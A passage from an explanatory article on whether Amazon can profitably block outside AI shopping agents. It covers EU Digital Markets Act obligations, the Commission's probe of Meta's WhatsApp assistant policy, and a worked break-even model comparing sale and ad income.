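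The Digital Markets Act has covered Amazon's marketplace and advertising business in the European Union since the European Commission designated them in 2023. The Act bars Amazon from ranking its own products and services more favorably than other companies'. It also requires Amazon to give customers, and outside services they authorize, continuous access to the customers' own data. An agent might use this right to obtain someone's order history, but the right does not extend to placing orders.

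In a closer European parallel, Meta is the company doing the blocking. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's decision to keep other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp's business tools. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy the same month. If regulators conclude that a dominant messaging service must admit rival assistants, Meta could use the same reasoning against Amazon. But it would first have to defend its own exclusion of rivals, and Muse's reported users are so far all in the United States and Canada.

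### Whether shopping elsewhere puts pressure on Amazon

Without a legal duty to admit agents, Amazon faces pressure mainly from lost sales, which Musk's advice to buy elsewhere would cause. The amounts are small for now. In October Zuckerberg said that over a quarter of Muse's users shopped with it and that their average purchase was above $200. If a quarter of its 10 million users each made one $200 purchase a month, they would spend $1.5 billion every three months. That is about 1.3% of the $112.9 billion in North American sales that Amazon reported for the third quarter, and some of those purchases would not have been made on Amazon anyway.

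Amazon's loss also depends on how many refused customers come back and shop for themselves. Suppose, as an invented example, that Amazon earns $5 from selling a $100 item and another $10 from ads shown to a person looking for it. If it admits an agent that ignores ads, it earns $5 on every order. If it blocks the agent, it earns $15 from each customer who comes back and nothing from the rest. Blocking is then more profitable as long as more than a third of the customers come back, so Musk's advice would hurt Amazon only if more than two-thirds bought elsewhere.

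If the sale earns *m* and the ads earn *a*, blocking agents earns Amazon more when the share of customers who come back to shop themselves is above *m*/(*m* + *a*). Advertising income therefore makes a store more willing to refuse agents. Prime memberships and fast delivery have the same effect, because they bring customers back. Amazon would have less reason to refuse if the ads still worked on agents, or if the agent's maker paid a fee. With a fee of $10 an order, it would earn the same $15 from an agent as from a person, and would keep the customers a block would drive away. Jassy may have this sort of exchange in mind.

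The calculation covers a single order, but a customer who leaves may get used to the other store. Agents make this more likely because they remove much of the work of opening an account and learning a new website. Use of agents could also grow quickly. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that they would handle 10% to 20% of American online spending by 2030, or $190 billion to $385 billion. Jassy says few customers shop through outside agents today because the experience is "still not great." That gives Amazon a reason to wait, but it could change within a year or two.

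Amazon's talks with Meta suggest it takes this possibility seriously. Meta can offer Amazon millions of shoppers and already has agreements with its competitors. SpaceX has less to bargain with, since Grok Bot has far fewer users. A Grok Bot user who buys a filter from Walmart may get a good price, but is unlikely to change Amazon's policy unless many others do the same.
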